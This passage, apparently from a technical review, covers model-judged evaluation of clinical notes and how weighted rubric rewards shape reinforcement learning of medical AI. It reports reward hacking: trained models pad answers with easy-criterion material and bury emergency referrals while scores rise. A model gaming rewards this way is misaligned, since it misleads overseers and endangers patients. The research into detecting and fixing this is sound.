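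The team tested eight versions of a judge on nearly all the pairs. Some checked only for unsupported statements, while others also checked for missing information. Some gave a yes-or-no verdict and others a score from 0 to 10, either once or eight times. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges ranked the flawed note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When it was an omission, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

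In practice, a judge sees one note, with no correct version to compare it with. The table shows two of the eight versions and two methods that worked better.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 10, eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes-or-no verdict, eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| List the facts, then check each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
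| List and check the facts within one longer answer | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The yes-or-no judge caught the most omissions, but it also flagged almost a third of the complete notes. Rewording the instructions helped only a little. The instructions for one judge, which the team's company uses commercially, said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line didn't improve detection, but adding an instruction to report omissions raised the detection rate from 13.1% to 25.6%. The judge still flagged 12.1% of complete notes.

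Listing the facts first works better because the judge then answers many specific questions, such as whether the note mentions a kidney test in two weeks, instead of one vague question about whether anything is missing. How the judge combines the answers also matters. The complete notes contained an average of 95.3% of the listed facts, and the notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the percentage. With a percentage, as with a weighted sum, dozens of recorded facts can compensate for a missing allergy. In one test, a cutoff on this percentage caught 7.6% of omissions, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% from the same answers, with the same rate of false alarms.

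Neither of the better methods is good enough to use alone. Both miss most omissions, and they almost never detect that a fact is missing from its proper place if it appears elsewhere in the note. Checking each fact on a list separately is also a poor way to find fabrications, since a note can include every listed fact and still contain an invented drug.

The two methods flagged 22.4% and 44.2% of the real scribe notes that the strict audit had cleared. Some of these flags may have been correct, given how much the audit rejected. But a hospital would have to adjust either method on its own notes before relying on it.

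Most of the judges in the study had to answer without reasoning first. When one judge had room to reason, it ranked 67% of omission pairs correctly, up from 57%, but it was still better at finding added or altered text. A model from another company showed a similar gap. The researchers who ran the study also designed the fact-checking method, but they have published the test set and prompts for others to check.

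People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging* (Biro and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, though only a quarter to a third of the time. The task was different, so the figures don't show whether a doctor would do better than the models on clinical notes.

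A rubric should name the facts that matter. If the criterion is "The note is complete," the judge has to work out what might be missing. "The plan includes a kidney blood test in two weeks" gives the judge a specific item to look for, but someone has to write that criterion for Ann Reeve's visit.

### Who writes the criteria

Shah and colleagues used 1,646 of the rubrics that their 20 clinicians wrote. Each of the 823 cases had two rubrics, written by different clinicians. A rubric took about 18 minutes to write, which cost $29.50 at $100 an hour. OpenAI's o3 language model then wrote one rubric for each case from the same material, at about two cents each.

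To compare the three rubrics, the team had a model judge score ten notes per case with each one, and repeated this for all seven versions of the company's scribe. The team then used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly two rubrics ranked the ten notes.

| Versions of the scribe | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's rubric and the model's |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
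| Last three | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

Ten notes make 45 pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics put about 32 of them in the same order and 13 in the opposite order. Even two clinicians' rubrics therefore often differ on which note is better.

By the last three versions, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did. But about two-thirds of this change came from the clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other. The later notes were better and their scores bunched near the top, which made them harder to rank. Shah and colleagues attribute the rest of the change to improvement in the model's rubrics, but that seems unlikely because o3 wrote only one rubric per case and the same rubrics were used for every version. The later notes may instead have differed in ways that the model's rubrics captured better.

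Agreement in ranking also can't reveal mistakes that the rubrics share. The same judge applied all of them, so if it overlooked a missing allergy under one rubric, it could easily do so under the others. Every rubric had to include a criterion on overall completeness, the kind of open question that judges handled badly in the omission study.

The judge gave nearly the same scores when it graded the same note twice, so random variation is not a major problem. But a judge can make the same mistake every time, and a model trained on its scores can learn to exploit that mistake.

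The model's rubrics are cheap enough to be useful for routine comparisons, with clinicians' rubrics as a check. The study gives less evidence that they can identify the one fact in a case that a note must not get wrong, because two rubrics can rank notes similarly while giving that fact very different weights.

Zhou and colleagues tried to capture clinicians' priorities without having them write a rubric for every case. They started with written comments and star ratings from about 22,000 real visits. A language model turned the comments into yes-or-no questions, and the team merged duplicates and removed questions that didn't apply to every visit.

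They also tested whether a model judge could apply each question. For every question, they took ten notes that passed it and had a model rewrite them to fail it. They discarded the question if the judge failed fewer than seven of the ten rewritten notes. This is a sensible test for any rubric, because weighting a criterion heavily doesn't help if the judge can't tell when a note fails it.

The team compared the final checklist, which had 25 questions about the assessment and plan, with ten questions that a model had written without seeing clinicians' comments. Experts had compared 109 pairs of notes, and the notes they preferred scored significantly higher on the longer checklist but not on the shorter one. The longer checklist also predicted star ratings more accurately (70% against 62%). For that test, the team matched the questions to the clinicians' comments instead of having a judge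 answer them from the notes. The result therefore shows that the questions covered what clinicians praised or complained about, but not that a note's checklist score would predict its rating.

A checklist that applies to every visit can't include Ann Reeve's drug or her kidney test, so it can't replace criteria for the individual case. It also reflects only what clinicians noticed and chose to mention. They will complain about a clumsy summary, but they can't report a plausible wrong dose that they missed.

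## How a weighted rubric becomes a training reward

With a language model as the judge, a developer can grade hundreds of thousands of answers without anyone reading each one, then train another model on the grades. A criterion's weight determines how many points a text loses in an audit, but training depends only on the differences in score between answers to the same question. Even a very heavy weight therefore has no effect when those answers all score the same on that criterion.

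### One training step

Suppose Ann Reeve has been taking ramipril for a week and asks a medical chatbot about her lips, which have started to swell. Swelling of this kind is a rare side effect of ramipril that can block the airway, so a good answer tells her to get emergency care. One training step on her question goes like this:

1. The policy (the model in training) writes several answers, often eight or sixteen. They differ because it chooses each word partly at random.
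2. The judge marks each criterion in the question's rubric as met or not met, for every answer.
3. A program combines the marks into one number per answer, the reward.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to make the high-reward answers more likely and the low-reward ones less likely.

The usual way to combine the marks is a normalised weighted sum. In the version used by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the reward *R* is:

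*R* = Σ |*w*ₖ| *c*ₖ / Σ |*w*ₖ|

- *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*. It is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid.
- |*w*ₖ| is the size of that weight without its sign.
- *c*ₖ is 1 if the answer earns the points for criterion *k* and 0 if it doesn't. An answer earns them by meeting a positive criterion or by not meeting a negative one.
- Σ means the sum over every criterion in the rubric.

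Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however many criteria the rubric has.

Suppose Ann's rubric has a weight of 10 for sending her to emergency care, 2 for each of five easy items, such as explaining what the swelling is, and −5 for telling her to take her next dose as usual. Ignoring the minus sign, the weights add up to 25, and an answer earns the 5 points for the negative item by not recommending the dose. An answer that sends her to emergency care, meets three easy criteria and doesn't recommend the next dose gets 21/25, or 0.84. If it does recommend the dose, it gets 16/25, or 0.64.

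*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a slightly different formula, which subtracts penalties, divides by the sum of the positive weights alone and sets any negative result to zero. An answer that recommends the next dose and meets one easy criterion would have −3 points, and one that recommends it and meets none would have −5. Both would get a reward of 0, so the policy can't learn that the second is worse.

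Negative weights are also easy to get backwards. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) includes an example rubric for a question about chest pain, in which the criterion "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions" has a weight of −2. The paper's scoring rule adds the weight of every criterion an answer meets, so a safe answer would lose two points.

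### Labels, weights and two ways to combine them

Gunjal and colleagues avoided this problem by wording every criterion as something the answer should do. A language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question and gave each one a label. The team then chose a weight for each label by hand.

| Label | Weight |
|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 |
| Pitfall (a common mistake that the answer avoids) | 0.9 |
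| Important | 0.7 |
| Optional | 0.3 |

Four optional criteria together outweigh one essential criterion. The weights span a much narrower range than the earlier estimates of harm, in which a wrong dose was hundreds of times as bad as a clumsy sentence.

Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning the rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and a program computes the weighted sum. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the labels, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall, and they warn that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle".

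One possible reason is that a judge giving an overall rating can treat a missed emergency as decisive, which a sum with these weights can't do. But a rating of 4 doesn't show which criteria the answer missed or how much each one counted.

In a test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a policy trained with model-written rubrics scored 35.9% if the rubric writer had seen a reference answer and 32.0% if it hadn't. A policy trained with physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. One generic rubric for every question worked less well because it left out each question's specific requirements.

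### How a heavy criterion cancels out

Most of this research trains the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same question, so it doesn't need a second network to predict what a typical reward would be. Each answer gets an advantage, *A*:

*A* = (*R* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

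Now suppose all eight answers fail to send Ann to emergency care. The criterion adds nothing to any reward or to the mean. If all eight do send her, it adds the same amount to every reward and to the mean, so subtracting the mean removes it. Its weight is still part of the total that every reward is divided by, but this shrinks the differences between rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the weight has no effect on the advantage, whether it is 10 or 10,000.

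The table shows the advantages for eight answers to Ann's question. It leaves out the penalty to keep the arithmetic simple, so the rubric has one triage criterion (sending her to emergency care) and five easy criteria worth 2 points each.

| Answer | Easy criteria met | All eight miss triage, any weight | Only answer 8 gets triage right, weight 10 | Only answer 8 gets triage right, weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
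| 1 | 5 | +1.63 | +1.04 | −0.27 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | +0.82 | +0.28 | −0.33 |
| 4 and 5 | 3 | 0 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| 6 and 7 | 2 | −0.82 | −1.23 | −0.46 |
| 8 | 1 | −1.63 | +1.80 | +2.64 |

When all eight answers miss the triage, the policy learns only to meet more of the easy criteria. Answer 1 gets the largest advantage even though it leaves Ann at home with a closing airway. A policy can therefore score higher while its answers get worse, an effect that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured.

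When answer 8 alone gets the triage right, its advantage rises from the lowest in the group to the highest. The size of the weight now matters too. At a weight of 10, training still reinforces answer 1, because its five easy criteria keep it above the mean. At 100, training reinforces only answer 8. Extra weight beyond that has almost no effect, because it raises the standard deviation along with the reward, and one answer in a group of eight can't have an advantage above 2.65 (the square root of 7).

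Uniform criteria are very common in practice. *RuACT* (2026), from researchers at Zhejiang University and Huawei, makes the same cancellation argument and counts how often it applies. The team trained a small model on Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions, with eight answers per question. Across 122,768 observations of a criterion, every answer missed it in 25.2% of cases and every answer met it in 35.7%. About three-fifths of the judge's verdicts therefore gave the policy no direct signal.

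A model can improve on a criterion that gives it no direct training signal, because what it learns from other questions may carry over. Of the criteria that the untrained model had always missed, 35% were met by at least one of eight new answers after ordinary GRPO training.

Weights do help when answers differ. *RuACT* tested a version of GRPO that shifts weight towards the criteria that currently separate answers. This version raised the model's HealthBench score from 37.6% to 38.5%. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) tested weighting criteria by importance on general chat requests. This improved one small model's win rate by 41% over the untrained model, compared with 14% for equal weights.

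### Why a rare error gives almost no signal

Suppose an AI scribe names the wrong patient in one note in a thousand. A hospital that writes 100,000 notes a year would get about 100 such notes. If training generates eight notes per consultation, only about one group of eight in 125 would contain one. In the other 124 groups, every note names the right patient, so the identity criterion doesn't affect how the notes compare with each other.

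Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, trained a model to write visit notes from about 800 conversations. The model wrote three notes per conversation and went through the set three times, producing about 7,200 notes. If one note in a thousand named the wrong patient, that error would appear in about seven notes, while a clumsy sentence found in half of the notes would appear 3,600 times.

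A heavier weight can't make up for this. It has no effect in groups without an error, and in the few groups with one, the limit of 2.65 applies. Some versions of GRPO, including the one Jhaveri and colleagues describe, avoid the limit because they don't divide by the standard deviation, but the policy would still have only seven examples to learn from.

Seven examples are also hard to learn from, because the advantage applies to the whole note. If the note that says "Joan" also has the right dose and a clear plan, training makes all of it less likely. Such coincidences average out over thousands of examples, leaving the wrong name as the clear cause of the lower score, but they may not average out over seven.

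### Making the error common enough to learn from

A developer can add training cases in which the error is likely. For patient identity errors, these could be recordings where the name is inaudible, or where Ann talks at length about her sister Joan. If the policy got the name wrong in one of every five notes on these cases, 83% of groups of eight would contain both notes with the right name and notes with the wrong one, compared with 0.8% before.

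In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) build pairs of cases by copying a question, changing one fact that matters, such as the patient's age from 40 to 60, and giving each version its own rubric. A policy that ignores the age can't do well on both. Fan and Yoon also sort criteria into four severity classes, from "nice-to-have" to "contraindication", and shift weight towards groups of criteria that the policy often misses, without letting a lower class outweigh a higher one. They adjust whole groups because errors on any single criterion are too sparse to guide its weight. Their policies scored 2.5 to 3.2 points higher on the hard part of HealthBench, but they also changed the judging, so the pairs may explain only some of the gain.

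A scribe trained on many seeded recordings with inaudible names may start leaving the name blank even when it is clear. The developer therefore also needs to include ordinary cases, along with the criterion described earlier that penalises needless blanks.

The alternative is to keep the ordinary cases and sample more selectively. *DAPO* (2025) describes a popular method called dynamic sampling, which generates extra answers and drops the questions whose answers are all right or all wrong. This works for mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. With a rubric, the total rewards nearly always differ because the answers differ on the easy criteria, so a filter on the total would keep a group in which all eight answers miss the emergency.

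The developer could apply the filter to the identity criterion alone, but this would take a lot of computation. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that it takes, on average, 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1 answers to get at least one success and one failure, where *p* is the chance of success. For an error that occurs once in a thousand notes, this comes to 1,000 notes for a single consultation.

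Predicting where the errors will be takes less computation. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) estimates how hard each question is before the policy answers it, and trains only on those of intermediate difficulty. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model while it is writing and allocate more samples to the unfinished texts that seem most likely to end in the rare failure. They designed the method to estimate how often failures happen, so its value for training is untested, but a half-written note that already begins "Joan" would be a natural candidate for extra samples.

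More sampling is much less useful for a criterion that the policy almost never meets. When all eight answers missed a criterion, *RuACT* drew 64 more, and for 79% of these criteria none of the new answers met it. Yet the policy could usually meet such criteria when shown them. On 100 of them, adding the criterion to the question raised the share of answers that met it from 1% to 91%. *RuACT* therefore trained the policy to make its answers without the added criterion more like its answers with it. Combined with finer grading of the criteria that every answer met, this training raised the policy's HealthBench score from 37.6% to 40.1%.

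*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a Chinese medical model, describes a different comparison. During a simulated consultation, the reward for each exchange is reduced if it contains a violation, such as a safety risk or a repeated question. The training algorithm then compares this reduced reward with the group's mean before any reductions. If all eight consultations contain the same serious violation, all eight can fall below the mean, whereas in ordinary GRPO the penalty would cancel. This teaches the policy to avoid the violation, but it can't reinforce the right behaviour until at least one answer shows it, or penalise a rare error that never comes up.

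### A reward model trained on planted errors

Developers can also plant errors in finished notes and train a second model to recognise them. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this for the assessment and plan of visit notes in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*. They started with model-written notes that they treated as correct, replaced some sentences with false, invented or vague statements written by a language model, and deleted some steps or whole problems. Their reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and the note's score was the product of these probabilities. One very doubtful step could therefore give the whole note a very low score, much as a gate would.

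In a test on 80 consultations, the reward model picked the correct note over versions with planted errors in 79 (98.8%). Given three candidate notes, it picked the one physicians preferred in 45 (56.2%). Random choice would give 33%, and the best general-purpose models did somewhat worse than the reward model.

The first task was much easier than finding a wrong dose in an otherwise good note, because the flawed training notes averaged nearly five planted errors each and the team made the test notes the same way. The second result shows that physicians' preferences depend on more than the absence of such errors. A reward model can therefore be nearly perfect on planted errors and still be mediocre at picking the best of several plausible notes.

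Wang and colleagues used their model to select the best of 2,000 notes for a consultation, and left reinforcement learning to future work.

### Rewards that count claims

Later work on visit notes mostly bases the reward on claims, because that doesn't require anyone to write a rubric for each visit. A claim is a single statement of fact, such as "the patient takes ramipril". Jhaveri and colleagues, at the software company Oracle Health, had GPT-4o list the claims in each conversation. For every note the policy wrote, they measured recall, the share of the conversation's claims that the note contained, and precision, the share of the note's claims that the conversation supported. The reward was the F1 score, an average of the two that is low if either one is low. Training raised F1 on new conversations from 0.73 to 0.78, and both precision and recall improved.

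Every claim counts equally in this reward. If a note has 40 claims, a wrong dose and a wrong detail about the patient's holiday each lower its precision by 2.5 percentage points. The team also tried a gate that set the reward to zero when F1 was below 0.6. The gate shortened training from three passes to two with nearly the same results, but a note whose only mistake was a wrong dose would still score well above 0.6.

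*Baichuan-M3* reports that a policy can lower its measured rate of fabrication by adding many true statements of little value, as with errors per line. Its developers therefore merged claims that say the same thing and gave more weight to those that seemed central to the answer. They measured centrality by how closely a claim's meaning matches a sentence in the answer, which differs from how much harm the claim could do if false.

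Strict penalties made the policy write short, cautious answers. The penalty for fabrication therefore takes full effect only when an answer is otherwise very good, and inventing a drug in a poor answer barely reduces the reward.

*ASCRIBE* (Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to weighting claims by severity. The researchers worked with physicians to define six levels of clinical significance, from facts that affect the diagnosis to irrelevant facts. Before writing a note, the model being trained lists the facts in the conversation and assigns a level to each. The reward includes a score for assigning the right levels, but its completeness score still counts every fact equally.

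On 50 Thai consultations, the model trained with the full reward included 71.2% of the most significant facts in its notes, almost the same as the 71.0% with a reward for claim precision and recall alone. The share of supported statements rose from 84.8% to 87.1%. The lack of improvement on significant facts is not surprising, because the completeness reward gave no more credit for a drug allergy than for small talk.

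Both claim-based rewards did far better than ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap. The model trained with ROUGE-L as its reward wrote notes containing 33.9% of the facts in the conversation, fewer than the untrained model's 38.4%. *Bridging the Modality Gap in Long-Form Clinical Audio* (2026) still uses both a word-overlap score and a clinical-concept score in its reward for notes written directly from audio.

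Kalavantavanich and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their policies partly on the same measures they used as rewards, so some of the improvement may come from the policies learning what the judge accepts.

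## When easy criteria make up for a missed critical one

Researchers can test a model on criteria not used in training to see whether it has learned more than how to score well on its own reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) does this for medical advice. Training on a weighted sum taught the model to collect easy points, while its answers got worse by standards written by clinicians.

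### Higher coverage, worse answers

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on medical questions with rubrics of mostly 20 to 30 criteria. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and the reward was a weighted sum like the one in the previous section. After 300 training steps, the researchers scored the model's answers to HealthBench questions in two ways:

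- **Coverage** is the score on criteria specific to each question. These are the same kind of criteria the model trained on, and published studies usually report this score.
- **The held-out score** uses a separate set of criteria, which practising clinicians wrote and which played no part in training. They test whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

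Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the held-out score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The held-out score of a model twice the size fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the smaller model on 300 questions every 50 steps, most of the drop came in the first 50 steps, as its held-out score fell from 55.8 to 35.9. It ended at 23.8.

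One HealthBench user writes only "My baby has a fever." Under two held-out criteria, the answer must recommend care with enough urgency, without being alarmist or burying the emergency referral in text, and must either ask for the details that decide whether the baby needs emergency care or give advice for each likely situation. The trained model replied with 10,890 characters, roughly 1,800 words, and failed both criteria. When another user needed an ambulance, it wrote 2,165 characters before advising them to call 911.

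Language models did all of this scoring. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians' marks on HealthBench answers almost as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect). The gap was wider on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

The size of the fall depends a lot on the judge. A judge from the same model family as the one used in training recorded a drop of 8.2 points instead of 28.1. But the direction is well supported. Two judges also compared pairs of answers without a rubric. When a judge had a consistent preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 94%.

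### Equal points for unequal effort

In a weighted sum, a criterion earns the same points however hard it is to meet. A correct decision about emergency care may earn no more than a reminder to drink fluids, even though small models often get the clinical reasoning wrong and almost any model can add the reminder. A model can therefore raise its reward fastest by adding more reminders.

This argument shows which answers get a higher reward, but not that training will produce them. Before training any model, the researchers tested the claim about rewards. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions in several ways and measured how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale.

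| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Reword it without changing the meaning | +1.1 |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Add correct material that no criterion requires | +22.7 |
| Recommend a risky test that the patient doesn't need | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

Deleting the most important advice changed the reward no more than harmless rewording did. If the effects simply add up, an answer that drops this advice and names one extra item gains about 6 points. The deletion may have had so little effect because one criterion in thirty carries only about 3% of the points, and another sentence in the answer may still have met it.

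The largest gain came from adding correct, relevant material that nobody had requested. A model can therefore raise its reward by adding such material, even though this makes the important advice harder to find.

### Whether length is the cause

The trained model's answers averaged 11,700 characters, about four times as long as before. Mahmoud and colleagues also saw answers grow in their own training, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with whether answers met criteria about what to avoid. They describe this as a correlation and don't claim causation.

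*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the explanation by halving the maximum length during training. The answers became 42% shorter, but the held-out score barely changed, at 27.1. The paper concludes that length did not cause the collapse.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because the shortened answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's 3,000. All the small models in the study that scored above 45 after reinforcement learning averaged fewer than 5,000 characters. But one model trained with a different reward wrote 9,800 characters and still scored almost ten points higher than the length-limited one, so the content of an answer evidently matters too. A sharp rise in length is a good warning sign, but limiting length doesn't remove the incentive to pad.

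The models with short answers and high scores had all trained with a penalty for drifting from the untrained model. The penalty prevented most of the damage by keeping the models from learning much. With the strongest penalty, the weighted sum gave a held-out score of 49.3, but coverage reached only 28.4.

The researchers also checked whether the training data were to blame. They fine-tuned the untrained model to imitate example answers, each chosen from six candidates for its rubric score. Its held-out score rose to 66.3, and its coverage matched that of the best reward-trained models. The paper concludes that the data were not at fault, but the result also means that plain imitation gave the best medical advice in the study. The main drawback was that the model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2 to 59.5.

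### What tripling the critical weights shows

The table compares the main versions of the small model.

| Training | Held-out score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
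| Groups rewritten, with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

For the reweighted version, the researchers tripled the weight of every criterion tagged as critical. They set the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero and gave a small penalty to criteria that called for needless tests. The held-out score was no better than with the original weights.

This shows that tripling the weight of critical criteria was not enough with these rubrics, not that severity weights are useless in training. Only 13.5% of the criteria were critical, so if all the criteria had started with equal weights, tripling would have raised the critical ones to only about 32% of the available points. A weight of three is also far below the earlier estimates of relative harm, and any weight cancels out when all eight answers get the same mark on a criterion.

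The rubrics also had no criterion against burying the decision under other material. However heavily a developer weights "tells the user to call 911", an answer that gives that instruction on its second page will still earn every point.

Another of the paper's experiments supports this explanation. The researchers gave every rubric one more criterion, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. In a rubric of 30 criteria, it carried 6 to 15 times the weight of the average criterion. With an ordinary weighted sum, adding it raised the held-out score from 26.0 to 34.2, about as much as grouping the original criteria did, and coverage rose slightly too.

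The researchers don't count this as part of their remedy because the new criterion is so close to what the held-out criteria test, which is a fair reason for caution. Still, the experiment suggests that a heavily weighted criterion can work in a summed score if it describes the failure that actually occurs.

### Groups of criteria that must all hold

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, changes how the criteria combine:

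1. Before training, a language model reads each question and its rubric, and sorts the criteria into two to five groups. Each group covers one phase of care, such as ruling out an emergency or planning tests.
2. The model rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves.
3. It adds a failure clause, which is a condition that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. Delaying urgent care is one example.
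4. Each group receives the total weight of its criteria.
5. During training, the judge gives one verdict per group. An answer earns the group's points only if it meets every requirement and the failure clause doesn't apply.

The reward is the weight of the passing groups divided by the weight of all the groups. One training question came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria, worth 233 points, became four groups.

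| Group | Weight | One way to fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 | Not recommending urgent medical evaluation |
| Possible causes | 118 | Giving only harmless explanations |
| Expected tests | 36 | Leaving out a CT scan of both areas |
| Clear communication | 20 | Using jargon without explaining it |

In the original rubric, an answer that missed a 10-point criterion lost 4% of the reward. When the criteria are grouped, an answer that doesn't recommend urgent evaluation loses 59 points, or 25%, even if it lists every warning sign.

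Grouping also makes isolated easy points less valuable. Suppose a group has four criteria, and the model's chance of meeting each is independent of the others. Improving on one criterion raises the average reward only through responses that meet the other three. If the model meets each of those 90% of the time, it meets all three about 73% of the time. If it meets each half the time, it meets all three only 12.5% of the time, so improving on the fourth adds little reward.

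The edits described earlier had different effects under this reward. Naming an item added 2.2 points instead of 7.3, and recommending an unnecessary risky test lowered the score by 5.8. Deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 2.2, which is surprisingly little for a reward designed to protect that recommendation.

After training with ProRubric, the small model had a higher held-out score (36.8) and coverage (35.0) than with the weighted sum. Its reply about the baby's fever was half as long, at 5,277 characters, and met both criteria. The larger model's held-out score was 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with the weighted sum.

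Both models still scored well below the 54.1 and 62.5 of their untrained versions. Without a rubric, the two judges disagreed about whether training had helped the small model. Among pairs with a consistent preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the ProRubric answer about two-thirds of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's answer 80% of the time.

The shortfall occurs partly because the group scores are still added together. In the car accident example, an answer that fails the emergency group can earn 174 of 233 points, or 75%. The group for possible causes also weighs twice as much as the emergency group, because a group's weight comes from its criteria and not from the harm of failing it. A developer who wanted severity to count would have to set the group weights separately.

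Strict groups can be unfair as well. The emergency group in this example also fails if the answer doesn't tell the patient to avoid eating and drinking, so an answer that sent the patient straight to hospital could earn nothing for that advice.

ProRubric may help because no criterion earns points by itself, rather than because it is strict. Two other versions share this property and had almost the same held-out score. One gave partial credit for each group and scored 36.3. The other gave a single overall rating, which Gunjal and colleagues had already used and which requires no regrouping. Putting all the criteria into one group also led to a similar held-out score, but coverage was lower, at 33.5. With one group, all eight answers to a question received the same reward in about two-thirds of cases, which left the model nothing to learn from.

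Combining ProRubric with a moderate penalty for drifting may be the most practical option. This combination had a held-out score of 48.0 and coverage of 30.5, so the model learned something with a much smaller downside. With the same penalty, the weighted sum had a held-out score of only 27.9 and coverage of 27.7.

### Why the damage differs between subjects

The researchers also trained models on science, dialogue and writing, and scored them in every subject on the same four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition. With a weighted sum, scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing, where both judges preferred the trained model's work almost every time.

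The rubrics partly explain this pattern. Naming an item without discussing it earned 7.3 points in medicine but only 1.3 in writing, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. It earned nothing in science, where a criterion might require a particular step in a derivation. But adding unrequested material earned almost as much in writing (18.9) as in medicine (22.7), so both fields had an incentive to write more.

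The paper doesn't establish why writing improved. A plausible explanation is that people who ask for a story or a report often want a fuller text, while the parent of a feverish baby needs to find one decision quickly. If so, a reward that works for essays may not work for medical advice.

### Counting sentences that are unnecessary or false

Lowering the reward for padding discourages it more directly. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats rubric coverage as recall, the share of the required content that an answer includes. It adds precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are necessary and true.

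A language model decides which sentences are necessary by matching each one to the criteria it helps to meet. Each criterion has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences matched to it. Suppose Ann Reeve asks about her swollen lips, and the answer has one sentence directing her to emergency care and four explaining what the swelling is. The first sentence gets a full unit, and the other four get a quarter each. The model then sets a threshold and counts sentences with less credit as unnecessary. It checks separately whether each sentence is true.

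The reward combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) in a weighted harmonic mean:

*F* = (1 + β²) *PR* / (β²*P* + *R*)

A β above 1 gives more weight to recall, and a β below 1 gives more weight to precision. When β is 1, the result is the F1 score from the previous section, which limits how much a high value on one measure can make up for a low value on the other. An answer with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 gets an F1 score of 0.18, while an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

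Ryu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical questions and had GPT-5.4 judge the results.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to untrained model | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, more weight on things to avoid | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Coverage and precision, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

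Scoring precision as well as coverage cut the length by more than half while keeping most of the gain in recall. With β at 1.25, recall was 35.8, the same as with coverage alone, and precision was still 49.0. An ordinary average worked less well because the model could make up for missing content by writing fewer, safer sentences. Precision rose slightly, to 55.3, but recall dropped to 26.2.

Increasing the weight of criteria about things to avoid had little effect, which fits the result of tripling the critical weights. These criteria rule out specific mistakes, and a model can pad an answer without making any of them.

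When asked whether allergies cause coughing, the model trained on coverage alone gave a reasonable reply and signed off. It then added a note on when to seek immediate help, signed off again, and padded the answer by repeating the same advice several more times. The warning about difficulty breathing and a swollen throat came after the first sign-off, where many readers would have stopped.

On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-5.4's marks for factual correctness fell from 4.90 before training to 3.77 when the reward covered only coverage, but only to 4.81 when it also included precision. Marks for safety rose from 5.46 to 6.06 with precision included, although the reward never measured safety directly.

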